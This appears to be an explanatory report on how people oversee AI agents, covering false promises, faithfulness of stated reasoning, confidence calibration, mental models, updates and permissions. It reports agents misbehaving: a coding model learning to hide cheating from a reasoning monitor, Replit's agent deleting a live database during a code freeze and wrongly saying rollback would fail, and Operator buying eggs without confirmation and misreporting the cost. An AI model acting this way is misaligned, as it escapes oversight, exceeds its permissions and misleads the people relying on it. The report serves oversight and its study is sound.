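| Basic tools and a way to pass requests to staff | 23.7% |

GPT-6.1 Sol, a leading OpenAI model, failed on 4.4% of requests when it had no tools, and it never falsely reported an action in 5,860 replies. It mostly admitted that it couldn't do what the user wanted. GPT-6.1 Sol graded all the replies, including its own, so its figures may make it look somewhat better than it is.

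The 45.9% doesn't estimate how often small models do this in ordinary use, because the requests all invited a promise and the researchers wrote about half of them from templates. With no tools, the models failed on 52% of the template requests, compared with 26% of those adapted from voice-assistant commands and 12% of those from customer-support data. Two people who checked a sample also judged the automatic grader too strict. Removing its false alarms, without adding failures it missed, would leave a rate of at least 31.5%.

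Three fixes had different costs:

- Telling the models plainly what they could and couldn't do after the conversation cut the failure rate from 46% to 25% when they had no tools. It made no difference when they had a scheduler.
- Instructing them to use the right tool or decline cut failures by 41 percentage points without tools, but by only 4 points with a scheduler. The models with a scheduler also refused 9 points more of the requests they could have met.
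- Checking each reply automatically, and having the model rewrite any that failed, cut failures by 43 points without tools and 13 points with a scheduler. Refusals hardly rose with a scheduler.

The rewriting changed the reply but not the agent's actions, so the user got an honest answer but still no reminder. The airline's supervisor can run a similar check using the agent's logs. If the agent has promised to write on Friday and the log shows no call to a scheduler, she knows the traveler won't hear from it.

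### Whether the reasoning is faithful

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and an overseer may be able to read it. Researchers call this reasoning faithful if it gives the factors that led the model to its output. An explanation can be plausible and even correct without being faithful. Suppose the agent refuses a refund and writes that the fare doesn't allow one. That may be true, but the agent might have refused because the traveler's message was rude. It would then also refuse a rude traveler with a refundable ticket, which a supervisor who believed the explanation would not expect.

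Nobody can read the real reason directly from inside the model, so researchers ask it a related question and check whether its answer is the one the explanation implies. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) proposed this test in *Do Models Explain Themselves?* In their example, a model answers that eagles can fly and explains that all birds can fly. A reader would then expect it to say that penguins can fly too. If it doesn't, the explanation has misled the reader about the model. The researchers found that explanations from models including GPT-4 often led to wrong predictions, and that explanations people found more plausible did not lead to better ones.

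The test needs a baseline, because a reader can often guess the answer without an explanation. If $a_0$ is the share of changed cases that readers predict correctly without it and $a_1$ is the share they predict correctly with it, then

$$\text{gain} = \frac{a_1 - a_0}{1 - a_0}$$

is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers. For example, if a clerk correctly predicts 12 of 20 changed refund cases without the agent's reasoning and 16 with it, the gain is $(0.8 - 0.6)/(1 - 0.6) = 0.5$. A misleading explanation gives a negative gain.

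Early studies showed that a model's explanation can leave out what influenced its answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues gave models sample multiple-choice questions in which the right answer was always "A". The models then leaned toward "A" on new questions and gave reasons that did not mention the pattern. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic edited models' reasoning partway through. The edits changed the models' final answers on some tasks but made little difference on others.

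The models of that time had no special training in reasoning. Newer models have it, but the reasoning they write out can still omit important influences on their answers. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints about the answer to questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 about 39%.

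Other work from the same period found stated reasoning useful. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) had a monitor model look for cheating by another model that was learning to solve coding tasks. The monitor caught much more cheating when it could read the coding model's reasoning than when it saw only the actions. When the researchers penalized the coding model for reasoning that revealed cheating, it learned to cheat without revealing this in its reasoning. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne and colleagues, 2026) applied the changed-question test to 18 recent models. Reading a model's explanation improved predictions of its answers by 11% to 37% of the possible gain, more than reading an explanation written by another model did. Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were badly misleading.

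These findings are compatible because a hint can change a model's answer without the model having to write about it. A long task, however, often forces the model to work out intermediate steps in text, where a reader can follow them. An overseer can therefore learn a good deal from an agent's reasoning about its task, but much less from what that reasoning omits. A traveler's tone, for example, may have affected the result even if the reasoning never mentions it.

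Findings about one model may also not hold for its successor. In September 2026, OpenAI said that the reasoning of its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, had become less monitorable, meaning that it is harder to tell from the reasoning what the model is doing. An overseer who relies on reading an agent's reasoning should repeat the changed-question test when the agent's underlying model changes.

The overseer also has to read what the agent says. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) look at agents' reasoning to keep track of the agents, but several said that they skip it or give up because there is too much. One said that following it closely made them "more of a maintainer of AI" than a user.

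### The agent's estimate of its own chances

A stated chance of success is easier to use because it is one number. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, tested such estimates in three experiments. In the first, models from Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic estimated their chance of solving each of 1,140 short programming tasks before attempting it. All were overconfident. Most did better than chance at ranking the tasks by how likely they were to solve them. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this, although the Claude models showed some improvement.

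Experience of failure helped only some models. In the next experiment, a model received nine job offers in a row and saw the result of each job it accepted. Each job paid it a dollar if it succeeded and cost it a dollar if it failed, and the researchers had picked tasks so that it could solve about half. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to turn down about half the offers and started to make a profit. GPT-4.1 kept accepting almost as many as before and roughly broke even. At the end, every model still estimated its chance of success at more than 50%.

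The models accepted offers more readily when they gave themselves a higher chance of success. Their stated confidence was therefore a good predictor of which jobs they would take but a poor predictor of how those jobs would turn out. An airline that lets an agent decide which requests to pass to staff should expect the agent to handle too many itself.

For longer work, Barkan and colleagues asked ten models to estimate their chances of success after every tool call on 499 software-repair tasks. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they went on, although the researchers had expected estimates to improve as a model got to know the task. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model tested, became much less overconfident. The Sonnet models quickly gained confidence on tasks they would complete, so at first their estimates ranked tasks better by likelihood of success. But their confidence also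 slowly rose on tasks they would fail, and in the later steps their ranking was worse than at the start. Reasoning models did no better than the others.

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) used a second copy of the model to judge the first copy's work on 100 harder repair tasks. At different points, the second copy saw the task alone, part of the run, or the finished code. The table shows its average estimates.

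| Model | Actual success rate | Estimate at 25% of the run | At 50% | At 75% | Estimate from the finished code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% |

Here the estimates fell during the run, the opposite of what Barkan and colleagues saw with the Sonnet models. This could be because the working model rated itself in the earlier study, while here a separate copy reviewed the run, with a prompt that told it to look for signs of confusion. The estimates fell about as much on tasks that succeeded as on tasks that failed, so a drop would not help an overseer much in deciding which runs to stop.

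The estimates jumped again when they were made from finished code. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that plausible-looking work reassures the reviewer, and their discrimination scores are consistent with this. For all three models, estimates made before the run ranked the tasks slightly better than estimates made from the finished code (0.62 against 0.58 for GPT, 0.64 against 0.55 for Claude, and 0.53 against 0.51 for Gemini). With only 100 tasks, none of these differences is statistically clear, and all the scores are fairly close to 0.5, the score for random ranking.

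Telling the reviewer to look for bugs before giving a number made it less overconfident. In one case, the ordinary reviewer gave a one-line fix an 85% chance. The bug-hunting reviewer noticed that another part of the program would still leave out the new information and gave the fix 25%, and it did fail. Across the tasks, the calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude, at about twice the cost per task. GPT's estimates fell by about the same amount on successes and failures, which subtracting a constant would also achieve. Claude's and Gemini's estimates fell more on the failures, so the bug hunt may have added real information, though the sample was too small to be sure.

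Asking a different company's model for a second opinion may not help much either. On 87% of the tasks, all three models agreed before the run about whether the agent would succeed, but they were right on only 13% of those tasks.

Rabanser and colleagues report more encouraging results on calibration. They asked agents to rate their confidence after each task and found that calibration had improved noticeably in recent models, especially Claude models. Discrimination improved on the airline tasks but not on GAIA, where it got worse for some of the newest models. Differences in task difficulty may explain part of the contrast with Kaddour and colleagues. A model that always reports 75% confidence is well calibrated if it completes three quarters of its tasks, but badly calibrated if it completes only a quarter. Faulty grading also affects measured calibration, because an agent that solves a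 task but is marked wrong looks overconfident. Calibration improved when Rabanser and colleagues removed the airline tasks that contained errors.

Better calibration doesn't help an overseer choose which results to check if discrimination hasn't improved. The agent's confidence also seems to be a better guide to which tasks it can complete than to whether a particular run will succeed. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, two small untrained agents did simulated household chores and rated their confidence at each step. In the first three steps, these ratings distinguished tasks the agents would complete from tasks they wouldn't with a score of about 0.83. The scores for distinguishing successful from failed runs of the same task were 0.61 and 0.46, close to guessing. An overseer who already knows how often an agent completes a task may therefore learn little more from its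 early confidence.

### How people read expressed confidence

People often take confident text at face value. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found that people overestimated the accuracy of models' answers when they read the models' ordinary explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate.

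People respond to an AI's expressions of doubt. Kim and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people medical questions along with answers from a simulated AI search tool. When the answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less and got more of the questions right. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect, which could have been due to chance. The benefit depends on where the doubt appears, because a model that hedged on its correct answers and not on its wrong ones would make its readers worse off.

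Even accurate confidence estimates may not be enough to improve people's decisions. In an earlier experiment cited by He and colleagues, people saw AI predictions at different confidence levels, and matching their trust to the AI's accuracy did not by itself improve their decisions. A person who knows that a prediction has a 60% chance of being right also needs a better alternative to relying on it, such as the time to work out the answer herself.

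### Which report to ask for, and how to check it

The airline's supervisor can get the most from these reports by asking for each one when it is likely to be informative and recording how it turned out.

Before the run, she should ask for a plan that lists, for each step, the tool, the record it will change, the most it may charge and what the agent will do if the step fails. She reads the plan mainly to see whether the agent has understood the request. This is also a good time to ask the agent how likely it is to succeed, since estimates made after the work was finished were no better, and by then it may be too late to send the request to a person.

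During the run, she should ask for a new plan whenever the agent departs from the one she approved, and read it before the agent changes anything. Checking during a run can also save time. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), 48 people completed tasks 13.5% faster when they confirmed an agent's work at intermediate points rather than only at the end, and 81% preferred intermediate confirmation.

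After the agent finishes a task, a fresh copy of it can look for faults in the result. The supervisor should pay more attention to the faults the copy names than to the probability it gives, because she can check a fault. If the copy reports that the agent charged the wrong fare difference, she can look up the fare. She should also compare any promises in the agent's reply with its tool calls.

Suppose she logs the agent's stated chance for 60 requests, writes down the results, and gets this:

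| Agent's stated chance of success | Requests | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | 30 | 27 |
| 80% to 94% | 20 | 13 |
| Under 80% | 10 | 4 |

The agent is overconfident, but the overseer can correct for that by reading "95% or more" as 90% and "80% to 94%" as 65%. The agent's ratings also rank the requests fairly well by their chance of success, with a discrimination of about 0.75. If she checked the ten lowest-rated requests, she would find 6 of the 16 failures, compared with two or three in ten picked at random.

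She might have found the same failures without asking the agent anything. If the ten low ratings all went to missed connections, her earlier tests had already shown that the agent does badly on those. So she should also compare ratings within each type of request, to see whether the agent failed more often on the missed connections it rated lower than on the ones it rated higher. If it didn't, she can use the success rate for that type and stop asking for ratings.

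To test whether reading the agent's reasoning helps people predict its decisions, she can take 20 past cases and change one detail in each, such as the fare type or the traveler's tone. One clerk reads the agent's reasoning on the original case and predicts what it will do with the changed one. Another clerk predicts without reading the reasoning. The agent then handles each changed case several times. If the first clerk does no better than the second, reading the reasoning isn't helping on that kind of work, and the time it takes is better spent checking results.

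## Keeping one's picture of the agent accurate over time

By now the supervisor has success rates for each type of request, a few cases that depend on wording, and a record of how far to trust the agent's confidence. All of this describes the agent on the days she tested it. Between tests she relies on her mental model of the agent, which she began building before the first test from what she already believed about AI.

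### Where answers come from, and what the agent remembers

For *Building Appropriate Mental Models*, Brachman and colleagues (2025) had 24 employees of a large technology company look up information with an agentic chatbot. According to Sousa's summary in *Designing Agentic Systems with People in Mind* (2025), 17 participants described the chatbot in terms of search, and only nine mentioned anything like a language model. Search was a reasonable description because the chatbot was there to find information. But unlike a search engine, which shows pages that other people wrote, a language model writes the answer itself and can misstate a source.

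Many participants judged answers by simple signs such as length rather than by the credibility of the sources, and they were highly confident in some wrong answers. Sixteen participants wanted more detail about the system's reasoning, but only 11 of them opened the details available.

A similar belief may explain how people treat links. *Chatbots for News* (2026), from the news and technology research center CNTI, draws on interviews with 53 people in India and the United States who use chatbots at least weekly. In CNTI's *Where Information Comes From*, interviewees tended to take cited and linked sources as assurance that an answer was accurate. A link shows that a page exists, but the reader has to open it to learn whether it supports the answer.

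People are also confused about memory. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, describes two opposite beliefs, that these systems remember everything about a user and that they remember nothing. He separates three places where information can be:

- The model's learned numbers, which stay fixed once training ends.
- The text the model receives for the current task, which has a limited length.
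- Separate storage that the product may add, such as notes from earlier sessions or logs that the company keeps.

Suppose the supervisor tells the agent that it refunded the wrong fare, and the agent apologizes and gets the next refund right. The correction is in the text of that session, so the agent may repeat the mistake in a new session unless the software has saved the correction and supplies it again. A supervisor who expects the agent to learn the way an employee does will stop checking refunds too early.

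Mistaken beliefs about what an agent can access can do more damage. *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (Sanchez, Yun and colleagues, 2027), a workshop proposal, gives the example of a programmer who thinks a coding agent can't read the files listed in ".gitignore". That list only tells a version-control program which files to leave out of its records, so the programmer may unknowingly send passwords to an outside company.

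People can trust a system more despite having a simpler picture of it. In *Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 people about chatbots connected to other services. Participants had simpler pictures of third-party systems, such as ChatGPT with other companies' services, than of first-party ones such as Google's Gemini, but they trusted the third-party systems more and had fewer concerns about them.

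These studies are small and mostly record what people say. Sanchez and colleagues point out that researchers use different methods to study mental models (interviews, drawings, questionnaires and prediction tests), which makes the results hard to compare. The prediction test matters most for an overseer, since someone can describe a system badly and still know what it will do next.

### Does it help to know how the system works?

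One remedy would be to explain the system properly. Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Use to Oversight* with 48 people who had little experience of AI writing assistants. Each person spent 15 to 20 minutes writing a cover letter for a customer-service job. They could press a key to see up to five suggestions for continuing the text, and the researchers had planted a spelling or grammar mistake in two of every five suggestions.

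Half the participants first watched a four-minute video on how to use the assistant. The other half watched a nine-minute version that also explained how a language model produces suggestions, how the software filters them, and how the writer's own text affects them. The second group then did better on questions about how the system worked, so they had learned from the explanation.

The letters from the group with the longer video needed significantly more corrections per word, as counted by the grammar checker Grammarly, and this group accepted more faulty suggestions per word. The researchers had expected the opposite on both measures. The two groups were about equal in how often they asked for suggestions, how much they edited them, and how good the letters were apart from the errors. The group with the longer video also found the assistant easier to use, but this difference was not significant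 after correcting for the number of comparisons.

Rismani and colleagues suggest that the explanation made the assistant seem more competent, so people relied on it more. That is possible, but the result is fragile. An earlier pilot with eight people suggested the opposite. Faulty suggestions made up 11% of those accepted by people who knew how the system worked, and 22% of those accepted by the rest. The groups also differed in language background, with native English speakers making up two thirds of the group with the short video and 42% of the other group. The researchers found no sign that this affected which suggestions people accepted, but the check they describe didn't cover errors in the finished letters, and people writing in a second language may make more errors of their own.

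The safer conclusion is that explaining the mechanism didn't help people catch mistakes. This makes sense because the video described how the assistant chooses its words, and viewers couldn't learn from that description that two of every five suggestions contained an error. Unlike an autopilot's rulebook, a general account of language models doesn't include what an overseer needs to know, which is where this particular assistant fails.

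### What the overseers in a biology laboratory knew

Knowing the work itself seems to help more. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) report fieldwork for the research institute Data & Society in a computational biology laboratory whose team builds tests from ordinary lab tasks and runs agents such as Claude Code and Codex on them.

One task used video of fruit flies exposed to a light that switched on and off. The agent had to compare the flies' speed with the light on and off. The proper method is to calculate an average for each fly and then average over the flies. The agent's figures fell within the allowed margin, and the scientists at first believed it had succeeded. When they reviewed the run, they found that it had used one fly to represent the whole group, and that this fly happened to move at close to the average speed.

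If the overseer had checked only the result, she would have passed this run and concluded that the agent can do this analysis. Her mistake would have shown up only with another video, in which the chosen fly was unusually slow or fast.

In another task, the agent had to label whether a fly's leg was on the ground or in the air at each moment of its walk. Ryo, the lead researcher, first looked at a plot of the left and right legs, which should alternate when a fly walks. If the lines didn't alternate, something had gone wrong. But the plot wouldn't show every mistake. The programming languages Python and MATLAB start counting from zero and one, respectively, and an agent that doesn't adjust for this when moving data between them shifts every label by one video frame. The code still runs without errors, and the plot still looks plausible.

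Ryo and his colleagues knew a great deal about flies and how to analyze them. Everything they knew about the agent's habits came from going through its runs, and it could still surprise them. Ryo expected a sparse instruction to make the agent explore more and so produce more text than a detailed one. But in a small experiment, the agent used more tokens with the detailed instruction and did a little worse with the sparse one.

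Passi and Singh argue that an overseer needs to understand the system, see what it is doing, have control over it and be able to step in in time. In the systems they observed, builders put most effort into timely intervention, for example with confirmation prompts, because that is easier than giving a usable account of what an agent has done.

This was one laboratory, and its team's job was to find out how agents fail. Most overseers have other work to do and probably know less about their agents.

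### Why experience teaches slowly

Learning the agent's weaknesses by working with it takes the supervisor longer than one might expect, for several reasons.

Failures are rare and most go unseen. Suppose the agent handles 20 bookings a day and gets 5% wrong, and the supervisor checks two a day. She will find one error every ten working days on average. Now suppose the error rate doubles to 10%. Ten or more errors in 100 checks, which take her ten weeks, would be a clear warning, since the old rate would produce that many only about 3% of the time. But even at the doubled rate, she has only about a 55% chance of seeing that many. If only refunds are affected, she has far fewer relevant checks.

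Looking closely at each run also takes a lot of work. Passi and Singh cite a study in which five cooperating agents had to work out which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and following how they reached the answer meant reading 7,230 words.

The supervisor also sees how the agent performs only on tasks she delegates. Imagine that many supervisors each try an agent on partner-airline bookings, where it succeeds 90% of the time. About one in ten will see the first attempt fail. If they then stop delegating such bookings, they will go on thinking the agent can't do them, even if it improves, because they will never see it succeed. The others keep delegating, eventually see a failure, and adjust.

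Qi and Wang cite a theoretical paper in which de Véricourt and Gurkan similarly conclude that people who supervise a machine may never learn whether it is better than they are. This is partly because they explore too little and partly because they choose which cases to verify based on what they already believe. An overseer who checks only the bookings that worry her doesn't learn how the agent does on the others. When she overrules the agent without checking further, she doesn't learn whether it was right.

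Even when people see evidence against their picture of an agent, they may excuse it. CNTI's interviewees were forgiving when a chatbot gave a wrong answer, gently chiding it and asking for a correction, though they had no such patience with fixed text. This is reasonable if they want a usable answer, but it makes the agent harder to predict. Someone who remembers that the chatbot eventually got the answer right may forget that its first answer was wrong, and an agent acting alone has no one to ask it for a correction.

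For *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is*, Viana, Erickson and colleagues (2026) interviewed 36 graduate students at an American university, 35 of whom used language models, and found a recurring cycle. After a failure, a student notices a risk and takes a precaution, such as checking citations or changing her prompts. She then justifies the remaining risk, for instance by saying that the tool saves time or that everyone else uses it, and carries on until the next failure.

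The precautions often reflect real learning, since the students narrowed the tasks they handed over. A justification like "everyone uses it" is a reason to keep using the tool, but it has no bearing on how often the tool fails. The interviews can't show how accurate the students' pictures of the tool became, because nobody tested those pictures. Viana and colleagues also note that people eventually settled into stable habits with older technologies but never stop adapting to language models, partly because the models keep changing.

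In Qi and Wang's model, overrating an AI does more harm than underrating it. A person who underrates the AI wastes effort on checking but still gains as the AI improves, though more slowly. Correcting workers' beliefs is therefore most valuable to a firm when they overrate the AI. If they underrate it, the firm may even benefit from their extra care.

### What an update does to a learned picture

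An update can suddenly make an accurate picture of an agent wrong. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied this in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, before language-model agents existed. Participants made simulated decisions with an AI's recommendations and learned from feedback when to rely on it. The researchers then replaced the AI with a more accurate one. When the new AI made mistakes in the kinds of cases the old one had got right, people kept trusting it in those cases, and the team could do worse even with a more accurate AI.

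They proposed a measure of how far an update preserves what users have learned. Let $A_{\text{old}}(x)$ be 1 if the old version is right on case $x$ and 0 otherwise, and $A_{\text{new}}(x)$ the same for the new version. Then

$$\text{compatibility} = \frac{\sum_x A_{\text{old}}(x)\,A_{\text{new}}(x)}{\sum_x A_{\text{old}}(x)}$$

An update's compatibility is the share of the old version's successes that the new version keeps. On three prediction tasks (reoffending, deaths in hospital and credit risk), Bansal and colleagues found that ordinary retraining did not produce compatible updates. Penalizing new errors during training made updates more compatible but reduced accuracy somewhat.

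Suppose the airline's supervisor repeats her 60 tests after an update. She had been sending missed connections to her staff and leaving everything else to the agent.

| Type of request | Who handles it | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebooking after a missed connection | Staff | 4 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Refunding a canceled flight | Agent | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| The other four types | Agent | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
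| All types together | | 54 of 60 | 57 of 60 |

The success rate has risen from 90% to 95%, and compatibility is 51 out of 54, or 94%. But if she keeps her old arrangement, she will be worse off until she finds out what changed. The agent used to make no errors on the 50 cases it handles, and now it makes three, all on refunds. Its progress on missed connections doesn't help her, because it doesn't handle those cases.

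The participants in Bansal's experiment worked with a simple AI that gave one recommendation at a time. The evidence on language models and agents mostly shows that their behavior shifts, and doesn't measure how well people adjust. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, gave the same coding problems to the March and June versions of GPT-4. The share of answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. Much of the drop came from formatting marks that the June version put around its code, so it doesn't show that the code itself got worse. The marks would hardly matter to a programmer reading the answers, but they would break software that runs the answers automatically.

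An agent's behavior can also change without an announced update. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that three faults in its servers had intermittently degraded Claude's answers since August. One fault sent some requests to the wrong kind of server. In the worst hour it affected 16% of requests to one model, and while it lasted, about 30% of people using the coding agent Claude Code had at least one message misdirected. Users complained before the company understood the cause. Anthropic said its own evaluations had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A user who concluded during this period that the agent was bad at some kind of task might have been seeing the effects of the faults.

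### Teaching people where a model fails

If people learn slowly from their own experience with the agent, someone who has tested it could tell them what to expect. This has had better results than explaining how the system works, but the results are inconsistent.

Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior*, gave people short descriptions of how an AI performs on particular types of cases. Their 225 participants judged reviews, satellite images or pictures of birds. The descriptions could make people and AI more accurate together, because people caught more of the AI's failures and relied on it more where it was strong.

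*Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar et al., 2023) presents software that searches for groups of cases where people rely on an AI too much or too little, then uses a language model to describe each group. Participants practiced on examples and got feedback. This training raised accuracy by about 5% on a task of spotting traffic lights in road images. It made no clear difference on multiple-choice questions, perhaps because people relied on the explanations that came with the AI's answers instead. Showing people advice during the task without the training didn't help, and slowed them down.

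So practice seems to matter, and a list on its own can go unused. The kind of pattern probably matters too. "It misses traffic lights in the dark" is a single familiar idea, like the ranking rules that people in Popowski's study could predict. "It fails on infants with partner flights paid for partly in points" is harder to keep in mind while working. Some training may not improve prediction at all. The consultants who took a course on using GPT-4 did no better on the misleading business case.

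Another possibility is to change the system to fit what people already believe about it. *Understanding the Role of Mental Models in User Interaction* (2025) reports that users of a conversational question-answering system held conflicting pictures of how such a system works, and that the accuracy of those pictures affected how well their conversations went. Adapting the system's behavior to each user's picture improved success and efficiency, even when users weren't told about it. This approach suits a system that answers questions, but for an agent that acts, it could leave a wrong belief in place, such as the belief that the agent can't read certain files.

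None of these methods establishes how the agent will behave after its next update. A list of failures describes one version of the agent, and a well-trained overseer may trust an outdated list more than an untrained overseer would. Any such list needs to be labeled with its date and the agent version it covers.

### A log and a fixed set of tests

The supervisor can protect herself against most of this with two habits. The first is a log of forecasts, which corrects her picture while the agent stays the same:

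1. Each day, pick a few requests at random, including some that look routine.
2. Before the agent starts, write down the chance that it will succeed and any particular error she expects.
3. Check the result and write it beside the forecast.
4. Every month, have the agent redo a few cases of the types she normally keeps from it, on a copy of the booking system.
5. Score the forecasts by type, and rewrite the list of what the agent does well and badly.

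The random choice in the first step keeps her from checking only the bookings she already doubts, and the fourth step gives the agent a way to correct an unfair reputation. Writing the forecast first makes failures harder to excuse. If she gave a refund a 95% chance of success and it failed, the failure stays on the record, even if the agent corrected the mistake when she pointed it out.

She can also use the log to notice when something has changed. If her 95% estimate for refunds is correct, 40 checked refunds should include about two failures. Six or more would happen by chance only about once in 70 times, so if she sees that many, she should investigate rather than wait to see whether the next month is better.

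The second habit is to keep a fixed set of cases and rerun them whenever the model, its instructions or its tools change. The 60 cases from her earlier tests would do. The set should include cases the agent passed as well as ones it failed, because she most needs to know whether it still passes the cases it passed before.

One run of each case isn't enough to tell whether the update changed the agent. In the table above, the three failed refunds could be bad luck, since an agent that succeeds 90% of the time gets seven or fewer out of ten about 7% of the time. Running every case five times before and after the update makes the comparison clearer. A case with a steady 90% chance of success would go from five successes to two or fewer only about 0.5% of the time. When that happens to several refunds, she can be fairly sure the update changed something.

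She should compare the versions case by case and look at the steps as well as the results, because the biologists' one-fly shortcut would pass a test that compared only final numbers. A good test set therefore includes cases where a likely shortcut gives the wrong answer, such as a booking where the fare difference differs between passengers.

The laboratory team works similarly. It writes tasks that it can rerun with different agents, versions and wordings, and it separately checks whether an agent succeeds across several wordings and whether it succeeds repeatedly with one. An airline needs far fewer tasks than a research project, and a program can grade most of them by comparing records.

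Some changes to the agent come without notice. Running a dozen of the cases every week on an ordinary day will catch a lasting change within a week or two, though it could easily miss an intermittent fault. After a known update, the supervisor should check more refunds than usual until she has rerun the full set, because her list describes the agent as it was before the update.

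## Setting the agent's permissions when its behavior cannot be predicted

Even a careful supervisor can't forecast the outcome of every request. She may have seen too few similar cases, the agent may succeed on a case one time and fail on it the next, or an update may have made last month's results useless. But she can still limit what the agent is able to do. If she limits it so that a wrong forecast costs $50 rather than $50,000, the accuracy of her forecasts matters much less.

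### Likelihood and severity

How likely an agent is to do something unforeseen and how bad the result would be are separate questions. Engineers multiply the two answers to get a measure of risk. Rabanser and colleagues apply this formula, which they take from Kaplan and Garrick (1981), to agents:

$$\text{risk} = P(\text{violation}) \times E[\text{severity} \mid \text{violation}]$$

Here $P(\text{violation})$ is the share of runs in which the agent breaks a rule set in advance, such as not canceling a booking without the customer's consent. The other factor is the average severity of those runs. A language model reads the record of each run and rates the severity of any violations. A run counts as 0.25 if its worst violation was low severity, 0.5 if medium and 1 if high. An agent that breaks a rule in 8% of runs, always with low severity, has a risk of $0.08 \times 0.25 = 0.02$.

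On the airline tasks, the newest models broke the rules much less often than older ones, and the most capable model from each company did best. Most violations were of low or moderate severity, but the researchers warn that even rare severe ones, such as exposing a customer's data, could rule out using an agent for high-stakes work. They leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an agent that causes a catastrophe 1% of the time and behaves safely otherwise would still have a good average.

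The formula's result depends on the severity scale. An agent with low-severity violations in 10% of runs and one with high-severity violations in 2.5% of runs both have a risk of 0.025, because the worst violation scores only four times as high as the mildest. Real losses can differ by a factor of a thousand, so an overseer should weight violations by the losses she would face.

A test of this size (130 runs) can also miss rare violations. If a violation has a one-in-a-thousand chance of occurring in each run, the test would miss it about 88% of the time.

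### A 2% chance, 200 times over

Suppose an agent merges duplicate customer records, and on each run there is a 2% chance that it deletes a table it should have kept. If the runs are independent, the chance of at least one deletion in 200 runs is

$$1 - 0.98^{200} \approx 0.98$$

On average there will be four. The table shows the expected cost over the 200 runs, depending on whether the airline loses the data for good or restores it from a backup.

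| Chance of deletion per run | Data lost, $50,000 each time | Data restored, $50 each time |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $200,000 | $200 |
| 0.2% | $20,000 | $20 |

Making the agent ten times safer cuts the cost to a tenth, while the backup cuts it to a thousandth. The airline can also benefit from the backup without knowing the agent's error rate.

The backup has to work, though. If one restore in a hundred fails and the data is lost, the average cost of a deletion rises from $50 to about $550, and the 200 runs cost about $2,200. Most of that cost comes from failed restores, so the airline should practice restoring the data before it relies on the backup.

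The same arithmetic shows how much testing each arrangement needs. Suppose the supervisor accepts an expected loss of $1 per run. With the backup, she can tolerate a deletion in one run out of 50, and 149 runs without a deletion would rule out a higher rate at 95% confidence. Without the backup, she can tolerate a deletion in one run out of 50,000, and she would need about 150,000 runs without one. No airline will test an agent that often, so she can't get a forecast reliable enough to use without the backup.

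### Two incidents and what the overseer expected

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of a community for software companies, was trying out a coding agent from Replit. The project was under a code freeze, meaning that nothing was supposed to change the live system. According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), he had also told the agent not to change any code without permission. The agent deleted the live database, which he had expected it to leave alone. Fortune (2025) reports, citing his posts, that the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

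Lemkin had based his prediction on an instruction. Like a plan, an instruction can make an action less likely but can't rule it out. The freeze, whatever it consisted of, left the agent with working access to the live database.

The agent then told him that a rollback, which returns the project to an earlier state, would not work. The Stack notes that he seemed to believe this, although Replit's guide described a rollback feature that covered database changes. He eventually recovered the data. An overseer should learn what can be undone from the documentation and from testing, because the agent's answer may be as unreliable as its other claims about itself.

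Afterwards, Replit's chief executive announced an automatic separation between development and live databases, better rollback, and a mode in which the agent can only plan. None of these changes requires better predictions of what the agent will do.

Rabanser and colleagues argue that testing could have revealed the danger earlier. Testers could have rated the severity of the agent's errors, or reworded the instruction not to delete the database and checked whether the agent still followed it. This is plausible, but Rabanser and colleagues based their argument on published accounts and did not test Replit's agent.

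The other incident involved Operator, an OpenAI agent that used a web browser on its user's behalf. In a column reprinted by the NZ Herald, the Washington Post journalist Geoffrey Fowler describes asking it in 2025 to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered. He expected a price, and OpenAI's announcement, quoted by Futurism, said that Operator should ask for approval before any significant action, such as submitting an order. Fowler walked away from his computer, and a few minutes later he learned from his credit card app that Operator had bought eggs.

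The eggs cost $13.19, and the tip and fees brought the total to $31.43, but Operator reported $19.68. Fowler had given it his logins for grocery services without thinking about the cards he had saved there. OpenAI's launch post describes training Operator to hand control to the user when a task requires payment details, but paying with a saved card doesn't require entering any, so that safeguard may never have been triggered.

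OpenAI told Fowler that it was examining why Operator "occasionally doesn't send confirmations". A safeguard that depends on the model to request confirmation can fail, and the user can't see how often. A spending limit on the card would have worked whether or not Operator asked.

### What OpenAI's evaluators had not anticipated

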